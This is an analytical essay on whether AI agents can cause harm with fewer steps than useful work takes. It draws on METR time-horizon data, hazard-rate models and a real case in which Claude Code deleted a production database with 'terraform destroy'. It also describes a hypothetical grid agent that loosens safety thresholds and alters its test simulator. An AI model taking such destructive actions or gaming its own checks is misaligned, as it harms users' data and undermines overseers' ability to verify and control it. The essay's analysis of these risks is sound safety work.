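# Does destruction take fewer steps than construction for AI agents?

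## The claim and what counts as a step

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a command line or web browser, reads the result and chooses again. People who worry about such agents often rely on an older, more general idea, that breaking things is easier than making them. If this holds for agents, an agent too unreliable to finish a long task could still do great damage.

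In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how Anthropic's agent Claude Code deleted the database behind an online course platform on the night of 26 February 2026. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including 1,943,200 rows in one table. Students had filled the database answer by answer, and the agent deleted it with a single command, `terraform destroy`.

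### The argument and where its parts come from

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Great harm needs only a few correct actions.
2. Useful goals need many.
3. Unreliable agents fail mainly on long sequences of actions.
4. So an agent can be too unreliable to be useful and still be dangerous.

No writer discussed below makes this whole argument about AI agents. Its parts come from different people, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

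The scientist and author Gary Marcus comes closest to making this argument in his 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. He states the premise about great harm when he writes that "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world" and holds that power, which often means access, matters more than intelligence. He also gives a version of the conclusion, since his near-term worry is "mediocre AI" that is unreliable but widely used and connected to a great deal of other software. He leaves out the middle of the argument, because he does not compare the length of useful work with the length of harmful work, or say that unreliable systems fail on long tasks in particular.

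For that, the nearest thing to evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The length is in human time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. Each model then attempts each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and the researchers fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a human a time *t* is

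p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b*, a positive number, sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, and it drops as tasks get longer.

This supports the premise about long sequences, but less directly than it seems to. An hour of expert work may contain five hard decisions or three hundred easy ones, and the curve does not distinguish them. The horizon also does not measure how long the agent runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares METR's figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, with the company's own records of Claude Code. In those records, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes.

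METR (2026) warns that an agent's 50% horizon does not mean people can hand over every shorter task. Where mistakes have serious consequences and results are hard to check, a task may need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. Under the formula, if *b* were 1 (a value chosen here only for easy arithmetic), an agent with a five-hour horizon would reach 98% only on tasks of about six minutes or less.

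That 98% also points to an asymmetry that would exist even if construction and destruction took the same number of actions. The same agent can be barely worth having because it does a critical job correctly only 49 times out of 50, and dangerous because it wipes the wrong database one time in 50. Some of the conclusion's appeal probably comes from this difference in how much failure people can tolerate, and is wrongly credited to the three premises.

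Two essays that seem to support the argument do not. In *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, a writer posting as yrimon warns that systems well short of superintelligence could kill everyone. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of a human mind.) Yet yrimon calls the systems of the day unthreatening because they were bad at long and complicated tasks. Agents have improved enormously at such tasks since then, so the description is out of date, but the reasoning still contradicts the argument because it implies that failing at long tasks makes a system safe. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* examines whether a moderately intelligent AI could cause a catastrophe because human institutions respond so badly. However, its systems are slightly above human level, and one of its main scenarios is slow research on a supervirus, with extensive experiments,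 while nobody with authority intervenes. That scenario requires a long sequence of correct actions, so it doesn't support the idea that destruction takes few steps.

The more familiar case for alarm about AI runs in the opposite direction. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* rests on systems that have bad goals and the competence to achieve them, and it leaves open how easily and with how few resources such systems could cause destruction. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that the danger lies in plans that achieve very hard goals, and that it grows with the difficulty of the goal. A randomly chosen plan that would succeed in, say, running a fast simulation of a human brain would very probably kill everyone if executed, because success at something so hard usually requires knowledge and capabilities that are enough for many other dangerous things.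 This thought experiment considers only plans that succeed, so we can learn little from it about an agent whose plans fail partway through.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) oppose the claim most directly, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, an agent chooses a policy, which is a complete rule for how to act, and a designer cares about the outcome. They call a policy uninformed if it contains no information about either the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. Their baseline is the average result of the best uninformed policy, and they call an agent's performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set at or below that baseline.

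Catastrophe in this model comes from competence. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to produce even one code change that the utility would accept. A superhumanly capable agent told to keep outages down would loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, since these cause most outages, and then alter the simulator that tests its code. Marklund and colleagues also prove that if designers limit an agent's capability enough, there is some objective under which it does better than the baseline. Such an agent is useful before it is dangerous, which reverses the order in the argument above.

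Random action is harmless in the model by assumption, and partly by definition, since the threshold for catastrophe cannot lie above what uninformed policies achieve. The unreliable agents in the argument are not random, however. An agent that gets nine steps in ten right knows a good deal about its surroundings, and the theorems establish little about such partly informed agents. In the grid example, someone at the utility also decides whether to accept the agent's changes, whereas Grigorev's agent had no such obstacle once he let it run the command. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how one counts what other people have already put within the agent's reach.

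### Steps, chains and routes

A step is one action or decision that must go right for a given outcome to occur. A chain is a sequence of steps that must all succeed. A route is one of several alternative chains that lead to the same outcome. A prior step is one that someone else has already taken, such as granting access, writing a tool or building a weapon. Counting steps with these definitions also requires deciding how finely to divide the action, where to start and exactly what the outcome is.

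The number of steps depends on how an event is divided. Counted in commands, one step destroyed Grigorev's database. The command was run in Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it has created in a state file. The magazine Fortune (2026) also found a single cause, a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev's own account contains about eight decisions and oversights. He put a new website into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. He left the state file on his old computer. He let the agent run Terraform, which started to build a second copy of everything, and then asked the agent to delete the copies. He gave it an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the old one, and later switched from deleting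 items one by one to using `terraform destroy`. Grigorev let the command run. The command can itself be divided into separate deletions of the database, the network and the load balancers, and those into disk operations, which could number in the millions.

All of these counts are correct, but it is a mistake to compare counts made at different levels, such as two words with two million rows. Terraform takes one command to create an empty database and one to destroy it, so there is no asymmetry at that level. The asymmetry is in the contents, which came from thousands of separate submissions and which no line of Terraform could recreate.

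A natural way to count an agent's steps is by tool call, a single request by the model to use one of its tools. Anthropic studied a sample of 998,481 tool calls and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and even an email to a customer can count as irreversible. The researchers could not link the calls into longer sequences, so the figure shows how often agents take actions that appear irreversible, but not how many calls it takes to do serious harm.

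The starting point matters just as much. Marcus's idiot needs only one action because thousands of people spent decades building the weapons and the system that launches them. A commenter on yrimon's essay makes the same point by saying that humanity already has a gun to its own head and someone only has to fire it. Counting from the last prior step fairly measures the danger from the person who holds the codes, but it is a badly misleading measure of how hard it is to destroy a city.

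With AI agents, the prior steps are often small and routine. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, traces a set of incidents to the agents having tools for irreversible actions (sending emails, executing code and modifying databases). Users also approve actions in advance. In Anthropic's data, newer users of Claude Code switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Each such choice removes the step of getting a human's consent from any harmful chain of actions that would otherwise have needed it.

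Builders also benefit from prior steps. Amazon's cloud service still held a copy of Grigorev's database that he could not see, and its staff had restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. If we count each side from its last prior step, the deletion took one command and the recovery took a day of support calls and rebuilding. Without that copy, the records of the older courses would have been permanently lost.

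The comparison also depends on how precisely the outcome is specified. Grigorev's request was itself for a deletion, but he wanted the agent to remove only the new duplicates, which was harder because the agent had to tell them apart from everything else. A vast number of different actions would make some data disappear, but very few would remove those resources and no others. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, an outcome for a coding agent is a record of everything it will observe from then on, and a single record might take terabytes to write down. A vague description such as "something breaks" covers an immense number of these records, while a useful goal usually covers far fewer.

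### Length, routes and difficulty

The phrase "a few correct actions" refers to the length of the shortest chain. People often take it to also mean that there are many routes to the harm and that each step is easy, but these properties don't always go together. For example, guessing a ten-digit code takes one step but has a one in ten billion chance of success, whereas twenty steps that each succeed 99% of the time will all succeed about 82% of the time. The number of routes matters most to an agent that acts blindly, because each extra route is another way to cause the harm by accident. An agent that can look around and choose needs only one route that is easy enough.

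To build a bridge, engineers must survey the ground, calculate the loads, sink the foundations and join the parts so that they hold. Many designs would carry the traffic, but all of them take many steps to build. If any method will do, the shortest way to put the bridge out of use may be a single action by a ship's pilot, who steers into a pier. This takes only one step because others built the ship and put the pilot at the wheel. A person on foot with a hammer can easily strike the bridge anywhere, many times, but it will still stand. A telephone call might be enough to close the bridge for an afternoon, but that is a different and much smaller outcome.

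A demolition crew has to bring the same bridge down without harming the houses beside it, the water main beneath it or the boats on the river. Each of these conditions adds steps. The crew must work out which members carry the load, decide where to cut and in what order, predict where the pieces will fall and clear the area beforehand. The result is rubble in both cases, but the crew's work resembles construction, with calculations, inspections and a long series of steps in which one error can ruin the job.

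The bridge example suggests that the number of steps is more closely related to how narrow the target is than to whether the task is to build or destroy. Construction nearly always has a narrow target and vandalism a wide one, which would explain why the general saying seems true. But a saboteur who needs to bring down this particular bridge on a particular night without getting caught also has a narrow target.

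### Accidents and plans

So far we have assumed that somebody wants the outcome. In an accident nobody does, so no step has to succeed in serving a destructive aim. An investigator can reconstruct the eight or so events that were each necessary for the loss of Grigorev's database, but nobody had to discover them, put them in order or carry them out correctly. A long chain of causes may make an accident rare, but it doesn't make it difficult in the way that a long plan is.

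Frequent errors therefore make a plan to destroy something more likely to fail, but they also make accidents more likely. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* observes that agents work with less human oversight than chatbots, which leaves them more room to misread what a user wants. It is close to obvious that a useless agent can be dangerous by accident, since an error-prone agent with the power to delete things will eventually delete the wrong one if it runs often enough. That inference hardly depends on the three premises. They matter for planned destruction, where the agent has to find the steps and get them right, perhaps while people are trying to stop it. Marcus's "mediocre AI" covers both cases, since he worries about unreliable software with wide access and about criminals who use it on purpose.

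Some harms fit neither description well. Marklund and colleagues' grid agent aims for a low outage count, not a blackout, but getting the steps towards that aim right endangers the grid as a by-product. Something similar has happened on a small scale. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* recounts a bug at OpenAI that flipped the sign of the reward in a training run. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the training pushed the model towards the most explicit text it could produce. The team was asleep and noticed only when the run was over. The human error was a single wrong sign, and the training process otherwise worked as designed in producing the explicit model.

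## How success falls as a chain grows longer

The premise that unreliable agents fail mainly on long sequences rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a plan is a chain of *n* steps. Let p₁ be the chance that the agent gets the first step right, p₂ the chance that it gets the next one right given that the first went right, and so on. The chance that it completes the chain is the product of these rates:

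P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If every step has the same success rate *p*, the product becomes p^n. This shortcut assumes that the agent gets neither better nor worse as it goes along, and that it can't correct mistakes, so a single one makes the whole task fail. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make both assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to get a rough formula, then show by experiment that the per-step rate can change a great deal.

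Take a harmful plan of three steps and a useful project of sixty, with steps of the same size and difficulty.

| Per-step success rate | Completes 3 steps | Completes 60 steps | Advantage of the short chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 0.18% | about 400 times |
| 95% | 86% | 4.6% | 19 times |
| 99% | 97% | 55% | 1.8 times |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 94% | 1.06 times |

The argument is about an agent like the one in the 95% row, which will probably carry out the harmful plan and almost certainly fail at the useful project. The advantage in the last column equals p^(−57), because the chains differ by 57 steps, and it falls towards 1 as the agent improves. At 99.9% the agent can do both. The 95% row is also a somewhat favourable example for the argument, because the gap in percentage points between these two chains is widest (81 points) at almost exactly 95%.

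An agent can also be too unreliable for either job. If it gets half its steps right, it finishes the three-step plan only one time in eight. So "useless but dangerous" describes a band of reliability, with a floor as well as a ceiling. Sinha and colleagues' formula gives the edges. The chain length at which success falls to a chosen level *s* is

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

With *s* at one half, the formula gives about 14 steps for an agent that is right 95% of the time, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. To succeed more than half the time on three steps but less than half the time on sixty, an agent needs a per-step rate between about 79% and 98.9%. An agent can leave this band quickly. A rise from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to detect in a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible chain ten times longer.

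### Repeated attempts

Low odds on one attempt matter less if the agent can try again. At a per-step rate of 95%, the sixty-step project succeeds 4.6% of the time, so fifty independent attempts give a chance of at least one success of

1 − (1 − 0.046)^50 ≈ 91%

Repetition can't rescue every agent. At 90% per step, the same fifty attempts give about a 9% chance.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the agent always completed the same 4.6% of projects and never completed the rest, fifty attempts would be no better than one. METR found something between these extremes. On tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, close to the agent's 50% time horizon, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third and had mixed results on the remainder. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of success, six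 runs of a task would all have had the same result only about one time in 32. Retries therefore help on some tasks but not on others.

Retrying also requires that the agent can start again after a failure and that somebody can recognise a success. Programmers often meet both conditions, because they can run fifty versions of a program against a set of tests and keep the one that passes. An intruder whose first failure alerts the defender may get no second attempt. So repetition can favour the builder, even though the builder's chain is longer.

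Accidents are different because they can happen without anyone recognising them. If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of causing a serious accident in each working session, the chance of at least one in a thousand independent sessions is 63%.

### Half-lives and hazard rates

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Researchers who want to apply this arithmetic to measured results therefore often use a hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment of a task given no failure so far. They usually measure the moments in human working time. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant. This is the continuous version of p^n, and it gives

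S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where *S(t)* is the chance of success and, as before, *t* is the task's length in human time and *h* the 50% horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's together, and in general doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

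Under this model, a task's difficulty doesn't depend on how finely one divides it. One 60-minute task is exactly as hard as six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed, or a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute ones, so one would not have to choose a level of detail at which to count steps.

The model also predicts horizons for higher standards of reliability. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. In METR's early data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the set, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to 0.322, given the noise, and found that his curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two.

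Human results fitted a constant hazard less well. People in METR's study succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply about 6% success at twelve hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also noted that a mix of more and less able people would produce the same pattern even if each had a constant hazard, and that a mix of easier and harder tasks could do the same for AI agents.

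In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard. A new reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each further minute.

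The value of *k* makes a large difference to the comparison between harm and useful work. Suppose a harmful task takes half an agent's 50% horizon and a useful one takes ten times the horizon, which makes the useful task twenty times as long, as in the table. With a constant hazard, the agent succeeds at the harmful task 71% of the time and the useful one 0.1% of the time, a ratio of about 700. If *k* is 0.6, the rates are 63% and 6%, and the ratio falls to about ten. If *k* is 1.5, the agent completes the harmful task 78% of the time and the useful one about once in three billion attempts.

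### Why the curve cannot show how the hazard changes

Each point on a horizon curve comes from different tasks, so the curve reflects both how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task and how tasks differ from each other. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours for the agent, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the hazard is constant within every task. The average success rate drops by 28% between very short tasks and one-hour tasks, but by only about 7% between ten-hour and eleven-hour tasks. The hazard appears to have fallen because nearly all the successes at ten hours come from easy tasks.

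Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point. If the steepness *b* of METR's logistic curve is 1 or less, some mixture of constant hazards reproduces the curve exactly. In Zhao's model, where tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, the same curve is also compatible with any within-task *k* of at least *b*, including values above 1. Likewise, a Weibull fit of 0.6 shows only that the true within-task *k* is at least 0.6. METR therefore can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed through a task, however precisely it measures the curve.

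The curve is still useful for the comparison above, because it can be used to predict success on an unfamiliar ten-hour task from the same kind of collection without knowing why it has that shape. The within-task hazard matters when asking whether one particular plan becomes harder to finish with each added step.

To investigate that question, Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task. Imagine that an agent attempts a one-hour task twice, and compare the chance that both attempts succeed with its chance on a single two-hour task of the same kind. With a constant hazard the two chances are equal, because the agent faces two hours of the same risk either way. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of the long task is more dangerous than a fresh first hour, so two short successes are more likely than one long one. If the hazard falls, they are less likely. In symbols, the chance that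 two runs both succeed is

S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

so two successes at length *t* are as likely as one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. That multiple is 2 for a constant hazard, about 3.2 if *k* is 0.6 and about 1.4 if *k* is 2.

Zhao applied the test to two public releases of METR's data. The older release has 170 tasks. The newer one has 228, and the number that take eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Zhao's main analyses found no model in either release whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard, but Zhao states that this does not rule out a falling hazard.

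For the strongest models, the test gave some evidence of the opposite, a rising hazard. Zhao compared runs launched at different times, because runs launched together may share a technical fault, which would make their results agree and look like a rising hazard. In the older release, the intervals for all five leading models excluded a constant or falling average hazard. In the newer release, only five leading models had enough suitable runs, and three of them showed the same result. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only the tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, none of the ten leading models showed it.

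These results depend on several assumptions that the data can't verify. Runs of a task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed, the spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, and METR's curve must have the right general shape. Describing a hazard within a task also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer, but METR never observes the same task at two lengths. If long tasks pose harder problems from the start, the test could give the same result even if the risk doesn't grow within any of them. Zhao proposes stopping the same tasks at several points and running each version repeatedly, with deliberate errors added to some runs. Until someone does this on realistic work, a constant hazard seems a reasonable rough guide, and the claim that agents grow more reliable as a task proceeds has little support.

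### Time horizons in late 2026

Agents have become much better at long tasks since Ord first fitted his half-lives. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) reports that public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

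If a harmful task takes a human three hours, a useful one takes sixty, and the hazard is constant, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete the harmful task 12.5% of the time and the useful one almost never. With a 27-hour horizon, the chances are 93% and 21%, and after two more doublings they would be 98% and 68%. The best agents enter the "useless but dangerous" band when their horizon passes three hours and leave it when their horizon passes sixty. At the current pace, that twentyfold increase takes about 16 months. If the useful task were a thousand times as long as the harmful one, crossing the band would take about three years.

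The growth rate in this calculation is more certain than the length of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimates that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

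The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect substitute for its number of steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the data determine how difficulty for an AI rises with human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens the argument for short tasks, because a harmful task that takes a person three minutes is only slightly easier for an agent than one that takes thirty, at least if the tasks resemble those in METR's collection.

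Those tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A 27-hour horizon in programming is weak evidence of how well an agent would do on 27 hours of laboratory work.

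The required reliability can matter even more than the length. With a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. With a Weibull curve and *k* at 0.6, the limit is under two minutes. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", since the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well but differ by a factor of twenty at that level. A vandal who accepts even odds and can tolerate failure can attempt something that would take a person several days.

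### Repairing mistakes

So far one mistake has ended the attempt. In practice agents run tests, read error messages and change what they have done, and the effect on long chains is large. Suppose an agent notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its mistakes before they do lasting damage. Its effective per-step success rate becomes

p + (1 − p) × r

An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs 80% of its mistakes is as likely to complete a plan as one that gets 99% right and repairs none. Repairing 80% of mistakes raises the first agent's chance of completing sixty steps from 4.6% to 55%, and repairing 98% raises it to 94%. The chance of completing the three-step plan rises less, from 86% to 97% and then 99.7%, because it was already high.

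Dividing a project into checkable pieces has a similar effect. Suppose the sixty steps form twenty blocks of three, a reliable test follows each block, and the agent can attempt each block up to three times. At 95% per step and with independent attempts, it completes the whole project about 94% of the time and takes roughly ten extra steps. It has the same per-step rate as the agent that failed 19 times in 20, but after an error it now has to redo only three steps instead of losing the whole project. Much useful work can be divided this way, especially in software, so a step count alone can make construction look more fragile than it is.

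Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a very simple task. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers supplied the knowledge and the plan, so only the execution could go wrong. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of the initial group, Qwen3-32B, was completing the task less than half the time.

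A steady error rate could not explain this, because accuracy on individual turns fell as well. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' record of their own earlier answers. With a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, at least in the smaller models. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell. Errors in the record also lowered the accuracy of much larger models. This is probably because language models learn in training to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a record full of errors makes another error more likely.

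Models trained to reason before they answer did not show the effect. The accuracy of the reasoning versions of Qwen3 at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models execute much longer chains in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Under the p^n formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to a per-step success rate of about 99.99%. These models are from 2025, so today's best agents can probably execute even longer chains. However, the task was adding up numbers, which is much simpler than most work. It has only one right action at each turn, and the measure gives no credit for correcting a mistake.

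This makes a harmful chain of errors less inevitable than it appeared in early language models, but it can still happen when an agent trusts its own earlier conclusions. For example, if the agent concludes early on that a live database is a disposable copy, each later step may follow sensibly from that mistake.

### Scattered failures

Longer chains may also fail in a different way. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models many times on the same questions and divided the models' errors into bias and variance. Bias is error that repeats from run to run, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is error that changes between runs. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 when all the error is consistent and 1 when all of it varies between runs.

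Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and the number of actions they took, across science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Longer tasks are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs of the same task that took more actions than usual with runs that took fewer. The longer runs were considerably more incoherent, even though the two groups had similar average scores. Length may not be the cause, since an agent may take more actions because it has lost track of the task.

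Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more often like industrial accidents and less often like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If that is right, malfunction is unlikely to produce a long destructive plan, because scattered errors would tend to disrupt it just as they disrupt useful work. That is little reason to worry less about accidents, which don't require consistency from one run to the next. The models they tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, are also well behind those of late 2026. In one family of models, larger versions became more coherent on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest ones, so it's hard to say how coherent current agents would be on a task of a given length.

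Scattered errors are easier to average away than consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduced incoherence, as did letting models reason more. But the attempts have to be combined before the agent acts. A majority vote among five runs can stop one mistaken run from deleting a database, but not if each run can delete it directly.

### Actions that cannot be undone

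Self-correction helps only when a mistake can be undone. Sinha and colleagues regard it as promising for tasks where mistakes are acceptable and easy to reverse. In the formula above, *r* is zero for an irreversible step, however good the agent is at detecting errors. An agent that permanently deletes the wrong files can't recover them, even if it detects the mistake a second later.

An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs 98% of its mistakes makes about three mistakes in a sixty-step project and usually finishes anyway. Nearly all its failures come from the few mistakes it can't undo. Better repair therefore lets an agent complete longer useful chains but doesn't reduce the risk from irreversible mistakes. Protection against those comes mostly from outside the agent, through working copies, rules that require a person's consent before a deletion, and backups like the one that saved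 Grigorev's database.

Irreversibility offers less protection against planned destruction than one might expect. A saboteur, like a builder, can often rehearse, test and correct every step before the final one. Only the final step has to be right the first time, and if it is, the victim can't repair the damage.

An agent doing useful work can destroy something irreversibly by accident, and longer tasks give it more chances to do so. If one step in 100,000 is a mistaken and irreversible deletion, a sixty-step project has only a 0.06% chance of containing one, but ten thousand such projects would contain about six.

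## Why a working thing has many ways to fail

The comparison between a three-step harm and a sixty-step project assumed that the harm takes fewer steps. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011) defend a similar claim, that causing great harm is much easier than doing good on the same scale. They start from this premise to argue for research into biological ways of making people more moral, because they expect technology, including AI, to give perhaps millions of people the power to destroy life on Earth.

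Another philosopher, John Harris, called this premise "manifestly absurd". Its defenders argue that people have more chances to kill than to save, that a complex thing stops working if any one of countless conditions fails, and that killing someone removes a whole future, which no single rescue can guarantee. The second argument is the most relevant to the number of steps.

### Chances to kill and chances to save

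Persson and Savulescu suppose that most of their readers have a car and live near crowds. Any of these readers could drive into a crowd today and kill several people. Very few could save as many people today, because they would have to happen to be in the right place during an emergency that put many lives at risk. Harris offers the counterexample of Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up the plane. Persson and Savulescu reply that they never denied such rescues happen, and claim that the opportunity is rare and outside the rescuer's control.

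Persson and Savulescu are surely right about that, but an opportunity can be common and still take many steps to act on. Once Schuringa was within reach of the bomber, his rescue took about as few steps as the bombing would have. The driver needs few steps because other people built the car and the road, and because the crowd had already gathered. When they discuss charity, Persson and Savulescu deny donors full credit for the lives they save, since other people set up the aid agencies, but they don't make the same deduction for the driver.

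*Getting Moral Enhancement Right* concedes in a footnote that it needs to say more precisely what makes one means of killing more "accessible" than another. A means could be accessible to most people most of the time, or to some people some of the time. For AI agents, access depends largely on permissions. An agent with an administrator's password to a live database has the means to destroy its data in every session, while an agent that can only read the database does not.

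### The house of cards

A person stays alive only while many conditions hold, such as breathable air, a beating heart and a body temperature within a few degrees of normal. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which stands only while "all or most of the cards" stay in place and falls when one is taken away. They think the same is true of complex, organised states in general.

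A thing with *n* necessary conditions works when all of them hold and fails when any one of them doesn't. A builder therefore has to satisfy all *n* conditions, while a destroyer has *n* routes, because removing any single condition is enough. If the premise is true, it explains both why the shortest harmful chain is short and why there are so many routes.

The fact that a thing can fail in many ways doesn't show how hard any of them is to bring about. Nearly all life on Earth depends on sunlight, but nobody can switch off the Sun. And a thing that depends on *n* conditions doesn't necessarily take *n* steps to maintain. Persson and Savulescu write as if someone had to see to every condition, but most, such as oxygen in the air, hold without anyone's help. The argument therefore works better for building a thing than for preserving one that already exists.

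Harris's second counterexample is smallpox vaccination. He argues that a permanent preventive measure will probably save at least as many lives as the disease used to take. Persson and Savulescu reply that protecting people is harder than infecting them. The World Health Organization's eradication programme ran from 1967 to 1977 and had to cover every country, however badly managed, whereas English colonists spread the disease among Aboriginal Australians and American Indians by handing out infected blankets. They add that even if vaccination were as easy as infection, a killer could switch to another disease or weapon. The rescuer would have to block every such route to stop a killer who needs only one.

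The comparison with the blankets is uneven because the vaccinators' steps include the research behind the vaccine, while the colonists' steps don't include creating the disease, which already existed in nature.

Eradicating the virus was itself an act of destruction, and it took a very long time. The programme had to eliminate the virus from every country because any surviving chain of infection could have started the disease again. Unlike a house of cards, something that exists in many copies, each able to make more, can recover even after most of it is destroyed.

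### Duplicates and repairs

The words "or most" in the house of cards make a large difference. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, it needs all of them, and each works with probability 0.999. The machine then works with probability

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

Now give every part a duplicate, so that a pair fails only if both of its parts fail. The chance of that is one in a million for each pair, and the machine works with probability

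(1 − 0.001²)^1000 ≈ 99.9%

The second machine has twice as many parts, and on average two are broken at any time, but it fails about 600 times less often.

Duplicates also change how many parts someone must remove to stop the machine. The table covers machines in which every part works at the start, and it includes a third design in which ten of the 1,000 parts have no duplicate.

| Design | Chance that it works | Fewest removals that stop it | Random removals for at least an even chance of stopping it |
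|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single parts | 37% | 1 | 1 |
| 990 pairs and 10 single parts | 98.9% | 1 | 44 |
| 1,000 pairs | 99.9% | 2 | 53 |

Duplicates give much more protection against blunders than against an informed attacker. Duplicating every part makes the shortest deliberate attack only one step longer, but someone who removes parts at random needs 53 removals instead of one. In the middle row, where ten parts have no duplicate, a saboteur who knows which ten needs to remove only one of them, while a random removal hits one about once in 200 tries.

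These figures hold only if parts fail independently. If one failure in ten disables both parts of a pair, for example because they share a power supply, the fully duplicated machine works only about 90% of the time.

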